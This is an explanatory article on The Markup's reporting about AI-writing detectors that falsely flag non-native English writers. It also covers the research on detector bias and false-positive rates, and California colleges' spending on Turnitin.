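# The Markup's coverage of generative AI, including AI-writing detectors

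## The Markup and its 2023 story on AI-writing detectors

The Markup is a US nonprofit newsroom that investigates how technology affects people. Julia Angwin and Jeff Larson, formerly journalists at the investigative outlet ProPublica, founded it in 2018 with the media executive Sue Gardner. It specialises in algorithmic accountability reporting, which examines how automated systems affect people by testing the systems from outside or obtaining records about them. Since 2023 it has also covered generative AI, software that produces text or images on request. Its most visible stories on the subject concern AI-writing detectors that flagged international students' own work as AI-generated, and a New York City chatbot that told businesses to break the law.

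Gardner dismissed Angwin in April 2019, before The Markup had published anything, and most of the journalists resigned. By August Gardner and Larson had left, and Angwin was back as editor in chief, with the media lawyer Nabiha Syed as president. Publication began in February 2020. Sisi Wei took over from Angwin as editor in 2022. In April 2024 CalMatters, a nonprofit newsroom that covers California politics and policy, announced that it was acquiring The Markup. CalMatters then had 72 employees and The Markup 28, according to Nieman Lab's *Seeking “innovative,” “stable,” and “interested”* (2024). The Markup (2024) told readers that it would remain a separate publication and keep its national coverage. Syed left in June 2024, and The Markup now shares its leadership with CalMatters. As of September 2026, The Markup's *Team* page lists Neil Chase as chief executive, Kristen Go as editor in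 chief and Wei as chief impact officer.

In buying The Markup, CalMatters mainly acquired its way of working. In its announcement, CalMatters (2024) pointed to The Markup's data-driven investigations and to tools such as Blacklight, which readers had used to scan websites for privacy risks more than 13 million times. Nieman Lab noted that the newsroom often published code, data sets and statistical analysis alongside its stories.

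### An earlier investigation: mortgage approvals

The Markup's August 2021 investigation of mortgage lending is a good example of the method. In 2018 the reporter Emmanuel Martinez, then at another newsroom, had found racial gaps in mortgage denials in 61 metropolitan areas. The lending industry responded that he lacked three facts about each applicant: the debt-to-income ratio, the share of the property's value being borrowed, and the credit score. The federal government later began to publish the first two, so Martinez could check whether the gaps disappeared when he accounted for them.

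Martinez (2021) describes his method in *How We Investigated Racial Disparities in Federal Mortgage Data*. He started with more than 17 million applications made in 2019 and kept about 2.4 million. These were for loans without government insurance, for a home the buyer meant to live in, that the lender had either made or refused. He then ran a logistic regression, which estimates how much each factor changes the odds of a yes-or-no outcome while the others stay fixed. The national model had 17 factors, including race, income, loan amount and the two newly published ratios. Black applicants were still 1.8 times as likely to be denied as similar White applicants, Native American applicants 1.7 times, Asian and Pacific Islander applicants 1.5 times and Latino applicants 1.4 times.

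"Times as likely" is slightly imprecise here, because a logistic regression yields ratios of odds. If lenders refuse 10 percent of White applicants, the odds of refusal are 1 to 9. Multiplying those odds by 1.8 gives a refusal rate of about 17 percent, or 1.7 times the original. The difference is small at this refusal rate and does not change the main finding.

The Markup published the full method next to the story, having sent it to the industry's trade groups beforehand, and printed their objections. The main one was that credit scores were still missing. The Markup's *Investigating Racial Bias in Mortgage-Approval Algorithms* (2021), a newsletter by Angwin, conceded the point but added that the federal consumer finance bureau, which does have the scores, had found higher denial rates for people of color even with scores held constant. Angwin also named a limit that sits awkwardly with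 the investigation's title, *Denied: The Secret Bias Hidden in Mortgage-Approval Algorithms*. The data recorded lenders' final decisions. They did not include the output of the approval software of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two companies whose algorithms are central to the process. The analysis could therefore show a gap in outcomes, but it could not place that gap inside an algorithm. (Some later economic research has given unequal treatment a smaller part in the gap than earlier studies did.)

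### From mortgages to generative AI

Few of The Markup's stories on generative AI have used data on that scale. Some are original tests. For *California's fire protection agency made an AI chatbot* (2025), reporters put questions to the state wildfire agency's chatbot, and for *California colleges spend millions on faulty AI systems* (2026), they did the same at community colleges and also used contract records and a survey. Records are also central to a 2025 investigation of Turnitin in California, while *California’s Two Biggest School Districts Botched AI deals* (2024) covers failed purchases in Los Angeles and San Diego. A good deal of the coverage relays other people's research, such as an assessment by the advocacy group Common Sense Media, which concluded that AI systems can worsen addiction and self-harm. Other stories are interviews. In *Is text-generating AI an industry killer or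 just another wave of hype?*, Angwin (2023) asked the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan why he calls ChatGPT a "bullshit generator", and *The Secret Water Footprint of AI Technology* (2023) is a conversation with Shaolei Ren, who studies how much water AI consumes. The rest is mostly policy news, such as a report on some 30 AI regulations under consideration in California.

The August 2023 story combines interviews with research by others. Its subject grew out of teachers' alarm after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. ChatGPT runs on a large language model (LLM), a program trained on large amounts of text that writes by repeatedly predicting the next word or word fragment. An AI-writing detector is software that estimates whether an LLM wrote a text, or how much of it. The detectors in the story judge only the wording. A false positive occurs when a detector labels a human-written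 text as AI-generated, and the false positive rate is the share of human-written texts it mislabels.

International students have particular reason to worry about such errors. LLMs favour likely words, so their prose tends to be predictable, and detectors treat predictable words and simple sentences as signs of AI writing. People writing in a second language also tend to write simply, because they usually have a smaller vocabulary and less command of complex grammar. A detector can learn to penalise plain English without being programmed to, if the AI-generated texts in its training examples are the simpler ones.

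### The story of August 2023

The Markup published *AI Detection Tools Falsely Accuse International Students of Cheating*, by the reporter Tara García Mathewson, on 14 August 2023, as American campuses were about to reopen. The story begins with Taylor Hahn, who teaches at Johns Hopkins University. Turnitin, a plagiarism checker used by over 16,000 institutions, had added an AI-writing detector that April. In the spring, Hahn uploaded a student's paper for a communications course, and Turnitin labelled more than 90 percent of it as AI-generated. Hahn called the student to a video meeting, explained the result and asked for notes and other materials. The student, who had not known that AI was the issue, immediately produced drafts and highlighted PDFs, and Hahn concluded that the tool had made a mistake.

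In a second case, Hahn had worked with the student on the outline and drafts, but Turnitin still flagged most of the submitted paper. Over the semester, he noticed that the tool was much more likely to flag work by international students.

García Mathewson then asked students how being flagged would affect them. Hai Long Do, a Vietnamese student at Miami University in Ohio, feared for his grades and the merit scholarship that depends on them, but thought the harm to his reputation would be "much worse". Heewon Yang, a South Korean student at New York University, saw no way to protect herself against software that reacts to the way she uses language. Diane Larryeu, a French law student in New York, had a friend near Paris whose English essay a detector had flagged. Larryeu said that if it happened to her, she would explain herself to the teacher and hope to be believed.

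International students worried about their visas as well as their grades. The United States had nearly 950,000 of them, and their visas are tied to their studies. Universities routinely warn them that a finding of academic misconduct can lead to suspension or expulsion, which can undermine their right to stay in the country. Shyam Sharma, an associate professor at Stony Brook University who was writing a book on how the country educates international students, took the continued use of faulty detectors as a sign of how little institutions care about these students.

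Annie Chechitelli, Turnitin's chief product officer, responded that the company had trained the detector on writing by English speakers in the US and abroad and by multilingual students, so it should not have the bias in question. She said Turnitin was also studying whether the tool was less accurate on the work of non-native speakers. It had not published the research, but so far the tool did not appear to be less accurate. She acknowledged that the detector learns from patterns in its training essays to treat more complex writing as more likely to be human.

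OpenAI had already withdrawn its detector at the end of July because of its low accuracy, and the education nonprofits Quill.org and CommonLit had withdrawn theirs, saying that generative AI had become too sophisticated to detect. Turnitin had let institutions hide its AI indicator from instructors since June, though the software kept scoring papers in the background. The company said that 2 percent of customer institutions had done so by the end of July. That figure is weak evidence of satisfaction, since the option was weeks old and most campuses were on summer break.

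The University of Pittsburgh was among the 2 percent. Its teaching center told faculty at the end of June that it did not support any AI detector, because false positives could damage students' trust and motivation and lead to bad publicity and legal penalties. John Radziłowicz, the center's interim director of teaching support, said his team had tried a handful of detectors and found false positives too common to justify using them. International students were not central to that decision.

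### The weight of the accounts

Hahn's two cases are good evidence that Turnitin's detector produced false positives in ordinary teaching. The second is stronger because he had watched the paper develop and did not have to rely on material the student showed him afterwards. Neither is conclusive, because a student can write honest drafts and still have a chatbot rework the final version. But that would be odd with a paper the teacher had helped to draft, and one sound case is enough to establish that such errors happen.

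Hahn's impression that the tool was much more likely to flag international students compares two rates, but the story doesn't give the counts needed to calculate either. Suppose a teacher collects one paper each from ten international students and thirty others, and the detector flags three papers from the first group and two from the second. Those rates, 30 percent and 7 percent, would look like a pattern. Yet if five flags fell at random on the forty papers, a split at least that lopsided against the international students would occur about one time in eleven. Some of the flags might also be correct, so a teacher would have to establish who wrote each paper before counting errors. Hahn may well have been right, but his impression isn't enough to estimate how often the tool fails or how much the groups differ.

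The story has more evidence of what students could lose than of what any of them had lost. Do, Yang and Larryeu describe fears, but none of them reports having been flagged, and no one in the story loses a scholarship or a visa. The story does document a smaller harm, which is that a student who has done nothing wrong must prove it on the spot to the person who awards the grade. Hahn asked for evidence and listened, and his first student had kept everything. A student who writes in a single file and saves over it would have had much less to show.

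As with *Denied*, the headline goes somewhat further than the evidence. None of these accounts could support its general claim, for which the story relies on a Stanford University experiment in which seven detectors wrongly flagged 61 percent of texts by non-native English speakers. Turnitin, the only detector in Hahn's cases, was not among the seven, as The Markup says, so the experiment and Hahn's cases are evidence about different products. The experiment also concerned non-native speakers, while the headline refers to international students, an overlapping but different group.

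If detectors in general mistake plain, predictable prose for machine writing, Turnitin's probably does so to some extent, and Chechitelli's concession about complex writing supports that inference. Her defence still has some merit, because a detector trained on enough plain prose by multilingual students could, in principle, learn to tell it from plain prose by a machine. In August 2023, the only available measurements of whether Turnitin's detector had learned this were the company's own, which were still unpublished. Weixin Liang, one of the Stanford researchers, told García Mathewson that the approach seemed well-intentioned but that he wanted to see those results, along with "any third-party evaluations".

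## The experiment behind the story, and later tests of detectors

The Stanford experiment that García Mathewson cited tested whether detectors misclassify plain English as machine writing. The researchers based their explanation on perplexity, which measures how unpredictable a text is to a language model.

### Perplexity

At each point in a text, a language model gives every possible next word a probability. Perplexity summarises the probabilities of the words that the writer actually chose:

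perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

Here n is the number of words, and p₁ to pₙ are their probabilities. If four words have probabilities of 0.5, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.4, the product is 0.04. Its inverse is 25, and the fourth root of 25 gives a perplexity of about 2.2. On average, each word was as hard to predict as a choice between 2.2 equally likely words. For four less predictable words, with probabilities of 0.1, 0.05, 0.2 and 0.1, the product is 0.0001 and the perplexity is 10.

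A detector that relies on perplexity flags texts that score below some cutoff. AI-generated text tends to score low, but so does a sentence like "The internet is very useful for students", whoever wrote it. A lower cutoff would wrongly flag fewer people who write plainly, but it would also miss more AI writing. According to University of Kentucky CELT (2026), the university's teaching center, some genres, including descriptions of methods and definitions of well-established concepts, carry a higher risk of false positives because their conventions discourage unusual phrasing.

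### The Stanford experiment

Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023), in *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, ran two sets of essays through seven detectors in March 2023. One set contained 91 essays from a Chinese educational forum, written for the TOEFL, a test of English for non-native speakers. The other contained 88 essays by American eighth-graders (aged about 13 or 14). Both sets were older than ChatGPT, so the researchers could treat every essay flagged as AI-written as a mistake.

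The detectors were GPTZero, Originality.ai, Sapling, Crossplag, ZeroGPT, Quill.org's AI Writing Check and one that OpenAI had released in 2019 for its early model GPT-2. (OpenAI withdrew a later detector in July 2023.) Their average false positive rate was 61.22 percent on the TOEFL essays (390 wrong verdicts out of 637) and 5.19 percent on the American ones (32 out of 616). Of the 91 TOEFL essays, 18 were flagged by all seven detectors and 89 by at least one. A teacher who tried one free detector after another could have found support for suspecting almost any of the TOEFL writers.

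The 18 essays that every detector flagged had significantly lower perplexity than the rest. To test whether wording was responsible, the researchers asked ChatGPT to make the word choices in the TOEFL essays sound more like a native speaker's. The detectors' average flagging rate fell from 61.22 to 11.77 percent, and only one essay was still flagged by all seven. The researchers also had ChatGPT simplify the American essays as if a non-native speaker had written them, and the rate rose from 5.19 to 56.65 percent.

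The TOEFL result is more convincing. ChatGPT had reworded the American essays, so some of the new flags on them may have been correct. But the detectors flagged the TOEFL essays less often after a chatbot had revised them, when a good detector should have flagged them more often. That is hard to explain unless the detectors were reacting to the wording.

The same weakness helps people who do cheat. The detectors flagged up to 100 percent of 31 college application essays written by ChatGPT, but at most 13 percent after a second prompt for more literary language.

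The comparison between the two groups of writers is weaker evidence. The groups differed in age, country, schooling and task as well as first language, and any of these could affect how predictable an essay is. The researchers acknowledge that their samples were small. Chance can't explain a gap as wide as 61 percent against 5 percent, but it does make the smaller figures less certain. The seven detectors unanimously flagged 20 percent of the essays, but in a larger sample of similar essays that share could plausibly be anywhere from 13 to 29 percent.

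The Markup reported the 61 percent figure and the unanimous verdicts on about 20 percent of papers, but not the number of essays or the fact that the native speakers were eighth-graders. Readers of a story about universities would naturally assume that the experiment compared two groups of college students. The researchers' own discussion once refers to "college essays", which may have added to the confusion. The Markup also wrote that the detectors "almost never" made such mistakes with native speakers, but at a rate of 5.19 percent, a teacher with thirty honest students would expect one or two wrong flags on every assignment.

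### Turnitin's research and later changes

In October 2023, Turnitin published a test of whether its detector is biased against non-native writers. The company compared texts by native and non-native writers in two length ranges, 150 to 300 words and 300 words or more, using up to 2,000 texts for each of the four groups. On the longer texts, the false positive rates for both native and non-native writers were slightly above the company's target of 1 percent, and the gap between them was small and not statistically significant. On the shorter texts, the gap was larger and the error rate was significantly above the target. By then, Turnitin had set a 300-word minimum for its detector.

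The company also objected that all 91 TOEFL essays were under 150 words. If so, the Stanford figures are a poor guide to how well detectors work on full-length college papers.

Turnitin's test makes a large bias in longer texts unlikely. With 2,000 texts per group and error rates near 1 percent, a gap of one percentage point would probably have been statistically significant. A gap of half a point could easily have gone undetected, and it might still mean 50 percent more false accusations for non-native writers. Most of the texts by non-native writers were short, school-level tasks, because Turnitin had no comparable collection of full-length university work. So even this test did not cover papers like those of Hahn's students.

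According to CalMatters' *In California, Colleges Pay a Steep Price for Faulty AI Detectors* (2025), a joint investigation with The Markup, Turnitin has since fine-tuned its detector to avoid accusing non-native speakers more often than native speakers. The reporters gave no test results to support this, and Turnitin's executives did not respond to their requests for comment. The reporters also wrote that the detector misses much of the AI writing it scans, partly because Turnitin has become more cautious about what it flags. The company seems to accept these misses. In a statement for NPR's *Teachers are using software to see if students used AI* (2025), it ranked avoiding false accusations above catching all AI writing.

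### Larger tests of openly available detectors

Liang again describes the bias as systematic in his doctoral dissertation, *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2026). Tests on larger samples suggest that the bias varies widely between detectors.

Stowe, Afanaseva and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Bias in Machine-generated Text Detection*, tested 16 detectors, some of them variants of the same program, on 41,743 essays by American students in grades 6 to 12. English learners wrote 10,664 of the essays. The comparison is fairer than the Stanford one, since all the writers attended school in the same country and wrote persuasive essays. Most of the detectors were more likely to flag English learners, even after the team adjusted for perplexity, length, gender, race and economic status, but the effect was usually small. It was both statistically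 significant and responsible for more than 5 percent of the statistical model's predictive power in only four of the 16 detectors.

Adjusting for perplexity could hide part of the problem, because low perplexity may be why a detector flags English learners. But the unadjusted gaps were also small for most detectors. The three with much wider gaps, Ghostbuster, Zippy and one version of DeTeCtive, were poor detectors in general. Given one human-written and one AI-generated text, Ghostbuster gave the AI-generated text the higher score 67 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The other two did worse than guessing. Desklib, the most accurate detector at 99 percent, had almost no gap.

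Seven detectors flagged non-White English learners significantly more often than other students, while only one did so for White English learners. Part of this difference may be due to sample size, since there were nearly eight times as many non-White learners as White learners, which made smaller differences detectable for the non-White group. Three expert human annotators showed no significant bias, but they identified only 45 to 53 percent of texts correctly, about as well as guessing.

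*Who Writes What* (2025) found that English proficiency and language environment consistently affected detectors' accuracy. The study used a collection of essays by Asian learners of English that was also among the sources for Turnitin's test.

In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) ran 13 openly available detectors on 135,389 pairs of documents, mostly academic manuscripts and admissions essays. Each pair contained a non-native writer's original and a native speaker's edited version. On originals from 2018 to 2022, which the researchers treated as free of AI writing, false positive rates ranged from 0.0 to 100.0 percent. Four detectors wrongly flagged fewer than 1 percent of these originals, and six flagged more than 88 percent.

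The highest rates are partly an artefact of the method. Park and colleagues converted every detector's score to a scale from 0 to 1 and used 0.5 as the cutoff for all of them. Log-rank, the detector with the 100 percent rate, measures how high each word ranks on a language model's list of likely next words. Under the conversion formula, a text counted as human only if its typical word ranked about 245th or lower on that list, so almost any ordinary English would have been classified as AI-written.

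The effect of editing is more informative, because the author and the content stayed the same. Editing raised Fast-DetectGPT's false positive rate from 25.2 to 31.6 percent but lowered MAGE's, another detector, from 16.7 to 7.6 percent. Heavier editing generally went with larger shifts in the scores. Hiring an editor may therefore raise or lower a non-native writer's risk of being falsely flagged, depending on the detector. This complicates the Stanford result, in which more native-sounding wording lowered the average false positive rate.

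Park and colleagues had no native-speaker control group, so their results cannot show whether the detectors are biased against non-native writers. They did not test Turnitin or any other proprietary commercial detector. Jeong works for Wordvice, the editing company that supplied the documents.

Low perplexity may not explain every difference between groups. Chambers and Kelley (2026), in *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*, ran about 60,000 Reddit posts through OpenAI's 2019 detector. It flagged 1.9 percent of posts from forums for autistic people and 1.5 percent of posts from general forums. When the researchers used only posts longer than 300 words and cut each to 300 words, the rates were 1.7 and 1.2 percent. The posts from the autism forums did not have lower perplexity. The forum is a rough indicator of whether a writer is autistic, since anyone can post in either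 kind, and the difference is four or five posts in a thousand.

These rates are also unusually low for that detector. When Park and colleagues tested a version of it with the same cutoff, it flagged 93 percent of the older originals. The kind of text and the way each team set up the program may both account for some of the difference. A teacher could not use either result to predict how the detector would perform on college essays.

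### Independent tests of commercial detectors

Colleges buy commercial detectors, which have done much better in recent independent tests. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), Jabarian and Imas tested Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai on 1,992 human-written passages from before 2020, including news, novels, résumés and reviews. The three detectors wrongly flagged 1 percent or less of medium and long passages and at most 2.4 percent of short ones, while an open-source detector wrongly flagged between 31 and 78 percent, depending on the genre. But Jabarian and Imas chose the cutoffs that worked best on these same passages, so the results overstate the detectors' accuracy.

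Epoch AI, a research group, instead used the default settings of the versions available in June 2026. Its 495 human-written passages came from 99 established bloggers, fiction writers and scientists. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of them. Originality.ai flagged 19, or 4 percent, and 16 of those were fiction. All three were less reliable on passages in which an AI model imitated a particular author's style, and missed between 10 and 18 percent of them.

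GPTZero and Originality.ai were both among the seven detectors in the Stanford experiment, so the low rates probably reflect some real improvement since March 2023. GPTZero still uses perplexity and how much it varies across a text, so a detector can evidently use the measure without flagging many experienced writers. But these are also the people such a detector is least likely to harm. Neither test included a separate group of non-native writers or any student essays, so the low rates may not apply to them.

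Yang Jiang, a research scientist at the testing organisation ETS, and colleagues compared native and non-native writers. They built detectors for essays from the GRE, a graduate school admissions test, and reported nearly 100 percent accuracy. Accuracy that high leaves little room for a large bias, unless non-native speakers wrote only a tiny share of the essays. But detecting AI writing in essays for one exam is easier than detecting it in every kind of college assignment.

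### From error rates to accusations

A false positive rate does not by itself tell a teacher how likely a flag is to be wrong. That also depends on how many of the essays are AI-written. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 essays are, and that the detector catches 80 of them. The remaining 900 essays are honest work, and the number of wrong flags depends on the false positive rate:

| False positive rate | Wrong flags | All flags | Share of flags that are wrong |
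|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 9 | 89 | 10 percent |
| 5 percent | 45 | 125 | 36 percent |
| 61 percent | 549 | 629 | 87 percent |

At a false positive rate of 61 percent, a flag is almost worthless as evidence, because a flagged essay has a 13 percent chance of being AI-written, compared with 10 percent for an essay picked at random. At a rate of 1 percent, nine out of ten flags are right, but only if cheating is as common as in this example. If just 20 of the 1,000 essays were AI-written and the detector caught 16, the same 1 percent rate would add about 10 wrong flags, so 38 percent of all flags would be wrong.

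Small error rates also add up when teachers check everything. According to *AI Detectors Falsely Accuse Students of Cheating* (Davalos and Yin, 2024), about two-thirds of teachers report using detectors regularly. If a student submits 40 honest essays and each has an independent 1 percent risk of being wrongly flagged, the chance that at least one will be is about one in three. In practice, some students run a higher risk than others, and one who usually writes plainly could be flagged repeatedly.

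## Purchasing records, interviews and surveys on Turnitin in California

In June 2025, CalMatters and The Markup published an investigation of how Turnitin became so widespread in California's public colleges. García Mathewson, who wrote the 2023 story, and her colleagues used public records requests to obtain purchase orders from about 60 institutions, along with counts of academic dishonesty cases. They also interviewed dozens of students, instructors and administrators. Turnitin did not respond to their questions.

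### What the colleges paid

The reporters traced more than $15 million in Turnitin purchases at 57 institutions. The true total must be higher, because California has 149 public colleges and universities, and most that answered released only three to seven years of records. The California State University system spent more than $1.1 million on Turnitin in 2025, including an extra $163,000 for AI detection.

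College of the Canyons, a community college north of Los Angeles, released 21 years of Turnitin receipts. In 2005 it paid 75 cents per student, less than $6,500 in all. In 2025 it paid almost $47,000, more than seven times as much. Inflation explains little of the increase, since $6,500 in 2005 was worth roughly $11,000 in 2025. But the college was also buying more, as it had paid to build Turnitin into the online system where students hand in their work, and the 2025 price included AI detection.

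Integrating Turnitin also changed how instructors worked. Wendy Brill-Wynkoop, a photography professor who had tested Turnitin for the college in 2004, had mostly stopped using it and was pasting suspicious phrases into Google instead. She started reading Turnitin's reports again once they appeared next to the papers she was grading. The integrated version scans every assignment by default.

A companion story, The Markup's *Turnitin charged colleges vastly different amounts to detect plagarism*, compared what institutions paid for the same product in 2021–22, before the AI detector existed:

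| Institution | Price per student, 2021–22 |
|---|---|
| City University of New York (CUNY) | $1.79 |
| UC Berkeley | $2.11 |
| Cal State Long Beach | $3.03 |
| Antelope Valley College | $3.03 |
| UC Irvine Division of Continuing Education | $6.50 |

CUNY has 200,000 students, so some of the gap is probably a volume discount. Michel Davidoff, who helped centralise Cal State's technology purchasing before he retired in 2020, said reputation matters too, because every vendor wants Berkeley's logo on its website. Small, little-known colleges get the worst deals.

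California's community colleges can buy as a group through the Community College League of California, but league members pay more per student than Cal State does. In *Leading with Transparency* (2025), a reply to the investigation, the league blamed opaque vendor pricing and said members still pay significantly less than they would alone. It also stressed that each college decides whether to join a deal. That may be part of why they pay more, because Cal State won its latest discount by committing the whole system.

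### How much of the money bought AI detection

Most of the $15 million paid for plagiarism checking, which compares a paper with existing texts. The investigation's title, *In California, Colleges Pay a Steep Price for Faulty AI Detectors*, suggests instead that the money went on AI detection. Many of the purchases predate the AI detector, and Turnitin at first charged nothing extra for it. San Francisco State University told its staff that the free trial would end on 1 June 2024 (Alvarado, 2024, *Discontinuation of TurnItIn AI detection tool availability*).

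Cal State's contract gives the clearest separate price for AI detection. For 2025, Turnitin offered the plagiarism checker at $2.71 per student, or $3.19 with AI detection. Only six campuses took the upgrade. Leslie Kennedy, an assistant vice chancellor, told the company that campuses wanted the detector but couldn't afford it, and Turnitin offered another 13 percent off if she bought it for the whole system. She paid about $100,200 from the chancellor's office budget, and 16 more campuses got both tools for $3.12 per student, about 41 cents more than the plagiarism checker alone. The discount evidently applied only to the upgrade, since 13 percent off the full $3.19 would have been $2.78.

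This spending is not evidence that the detector works, and it is only moderate evidence that instructors want it. Sixteen of the 22 campuses had not bought the upgrade at the original price, and Cal Poly San Luis Obispo dropped Turnitin altogether in 2024 because too few of its faculty used it.

The colleges do have a case for renewing. Many instructors want a way to discourage students from handing in ChatGPT's work, and the AI upgrade is cheap. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media argued that colleges would do better to spend the $15 million on training instructors and explaining to students how they may use AI. But cancelling the upgrade alone would have freed only $163,000 in 2025, or about $7,400 for each of the 22 campuses, which wouldn't pay for much training. Colleges can also limit the harm through their rules. Fresno State's guide for 2025–26, *Turnitin AI Writing Detection Pilot*,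 tells instructors that a high score is not proof of misconduct and that they should talk to the student. Still, administrators at the Cal State chancellor's office, Cal State Northridge and the Los Angeles Community College District told the reporters that they did not use Turnitin in their own courses, though they defended their institutions' licences.

### The licence over student papers

Turnitin's terms also give the company "perpetual, irrevocable, non-exclusive, royalty-free, transferable and sublicensable" rights to the student writing it scans. The company can use a paper forever without paying for it and pass that right on to others. The student cannot withdraw permission but can still publish the paper elsewhere. By June 2025, Turnitin's database held 1.9 billion papers.

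Turnitin doesn't need such broad rights to catch students who hand in someone else's old paper, the use it has long promoted for its database. VeriCite, a competitor that made a deal with the state's community colleges in 2016, claimed no rights over students' work. It let instructors search papers only from campuses covered by the contract and allowed colleges to opt out of pooling their students' papers. After Turnitin bought VeriCite in 2018, those papers came under Turnitin's terms.

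The database later helped Turnitin build its AI detector, since it held a huge number of papers submitted before ChatGPT, which people almost certainly wrote themselves. In 2023, Annie Chechitelli defended the detector by saying that Turnitin had trained it on work by multilingual students, which depends on having papers like these. So the collection that critics object to may also make the detector less biased. But the students who wrote the papers had no say in this new use, and Brill-Wynkoop said that neither she nor her colleagues had foreseen it when they adopted the software. High school students in Virginia and Arizona sued Turnitin's parent company over copyright in 2007 and lost, but their case was about plagiarism checking.

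### Students and instructors

Nilka Desiree Abbas, a native Spanish speaker from Puerto Rico, took a political science course at San Bernardino Valley College in the summer of 2023. Her professor gave her a zero on an assignment, with a curt message saying she had used ChatGPT. Abbas said she hadn't. She passed the course with a B, but in her remaining courses she photographed her work in progress as evidence. She graduated the following spring.

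Abbas lost marks, whereas the students quoted in the 2023 story only feared they might. But her case is weaker evidence about detectors than Taylor Hahn's two cases at Johns Hopkins. Abbas suspects her English made the professor think of ChatGPT. The story about her does not name a detector or give the professor's side, so it documents a disputed accusation, not a confirmed false positive.

Turnitin flagged writing by Joshua Hurst, a student at Cal State Northridge, in spring 2024. He had not used ChatGPT but had cleaned up the text with Grammarly, a writing assistant that now uses the same kind of AI. His professor did not lower his grade. Jasmine Ruys, who oversees student conduct cases at College of the Canyons, often sees students who believe they were wrongly accused but who used AI without realising it. Some come from other colleges that supply the paid version of Grammarly.

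These cases are hard to count as either correct flags or false positives. If Grammarly only fixes a student's commas, the student still wrote the text. If it rewrites whole sentences, a detector may correctly flag the wording as produced by software, but the student may not have intended to cheat. Ruys wondered how polishing a draft with AI differs from getting help from a tutor. A more accurate detector wouldn't settle that question, because the answer depends on what the instructor allows.

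The interviews are more useful for understanding how students behave. Nearly all of the more than a dozen undergraduates interviewed had a strategy for avoiding false accusations. One freshman adds typos so that her writing looks less like AI's, and many students run their papers through Turnitin or other detectors before handing them in. So few interviews can't establish how common this is across California, but they show that detectors can take up honest students' time, and even make their writing worse, without flagging their work.

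Adam Kaiserman, who teaches English at College of the Canyons, plans to keep using Turnitin but did not describe it as very helpful. For him, the biggest giveaway of AI use is a quotation that doesn't appear in the reading, and the software isn't good at catching those. Its plagiarism reports point to a source he can check, while its AI reports only estimate how much of the text AI wrote.

### What the surveys measured

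The investigation used two national surveys of teenagers. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights nonprofit, surveyed 1,316 high school students between June and August 2024, according to CDT's *Out of Step* (2025). At The Markup's request, CDT asked the students whether they or someone they knew had been wrongly accused of using generative AI to cheat, and one in five said yes.

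Many students can know about the same case, so this survey result is not a false accusation rate. Suppose each student would hear about an accusation against any of ten friends. If accusations were spread at random, 20 percent of students would answer yes when only about 2 percent had been wrongly accused. According to K-12 Dive, an education news site, the result also includes accusations made "without any proof", and some of those students may have cheated. The accusations did not have to involve a detector.

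Common Sense Media asked teenagers about their own work, which makes its survey more informative. About 10 percent said a teacher had wrongly identified their work as AI-generated, as Klein (2024) reported for Education Week. The figure was 20 percent among Black teenagers, 10 percent among Latino teenagers and 7 percent among white teenagers. These figures still rely on the students' own accounts and are shares of students, not essays, so they can't be compared directly with a detector's false positive rate.

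Common Sense Media's researchers attributed the racial gap partly to bias among teachers. A detector could contribute to the gap even if it treated every text alike. If teachers check Black students' work twice as often, those students will get about twice as many false flags.

### School districts

NPR found in December 2025 that school districts from Utah to Alabama were spending thousands of dollars on detectors. Broward County in Florida, with more than 230,000 students, has a three-year Turnitin contract worth over $550,000. If it covers every student, that is about 80 cents each per year, roughly a quarter of what Cal State pays per student. Sherri Wilson, who runs the district's innovative learning programme, said the tool saves teachers time and they use it to start conversations, not to grade. Shaker Heights in Ohio pays about $5,600 a year for 27 teachers to use GPTZero. When an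 essay scores above 50 percent, one of those teachers, John Grady, checks how long the student spent writing and how many edits they made.

Purchasing records don't show some of the riskiest use of detectors, by teachers whose districts haven't bought one. Ailsa Ostovitz, a 17-year-old in Maryland, lost marks after her teacher used a detector that gave a 30.76 percent probability that she had used AI. Taken at face value, that score meant she probably hadn't. Her district does not pay for a detector and advises teachers not to rely on them. The teacher accepted that the work was hers only after meeting Ostovitz's mother. Ostovitz now spends about half an hour per assignment rewriting sentences that detectors flag.

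A CDT poll cited by NPR found that more than 40 percent of teachers of grades 6 to 12 used detectors in 2024–25. That is well below the two-thirds that Davalos and Yin reported in 2024, so the share of teachers who use them remains uncertain.

### Contracts since the investigation

Some universities have since dropped AI detection but kept plagiarism checking, including Washington State University in February 2026. In a memo to instructors, *Cancellation of Turnitin AI Detection software and the Use of AI Detectors*, Davis (2026) calculated that a 1 percent false positive rate would mean almost 1,485 wrong flags among the 148,547 pieces of work scanned in one semester. The actual number at that rate would be lower, because his calculation assumes that students wrote all of the work without AI. Davis also reported that in a third of AI misconduct cases between 2023 and 2025, the board found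 the student not responsible because the instructor had submitted only a detector's result. Some of those students may have used AI, but Turnitin says that a detector's result alone is not enough evidence.

Davis also listed UC Berkeley among the universities that have banned the detector in misconduct cases. Berkeley has a ten-year Turnitin contract worth nearly $1.2 million, so a large contract is a poor guide to whether a university relies on AI detection. Some Washington State instructors wanted to keep the tool. WSU Faculty Senate's *Turnitin AI Detection Cancellation and Faculty Support for Identifying Unauthorized AI Use* (2026) reports complaints that the university withdrew it mid-semester without warning, while instructors were dealing with substantial unauthorised AI use.

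Elsewhere the main issue has become Turnitin's licence to use student papers. Arcadia University in Pennsylvania decided to keep the detector after a trial, partly so that instructors would not upload papers to unvetted websites. It let the contract lapse in June 2026 because new terms would let Turnitin use student papers to develop AI products, according to the university's *Turnitin AI Writing Detection* (2026). Carrillo (2026) reported in *Turnitin user agreement changes postponed after Higher Education sector backlash* that similar terms caused an outcry in Britain and that Turnitin postponed them until at least September 2027.

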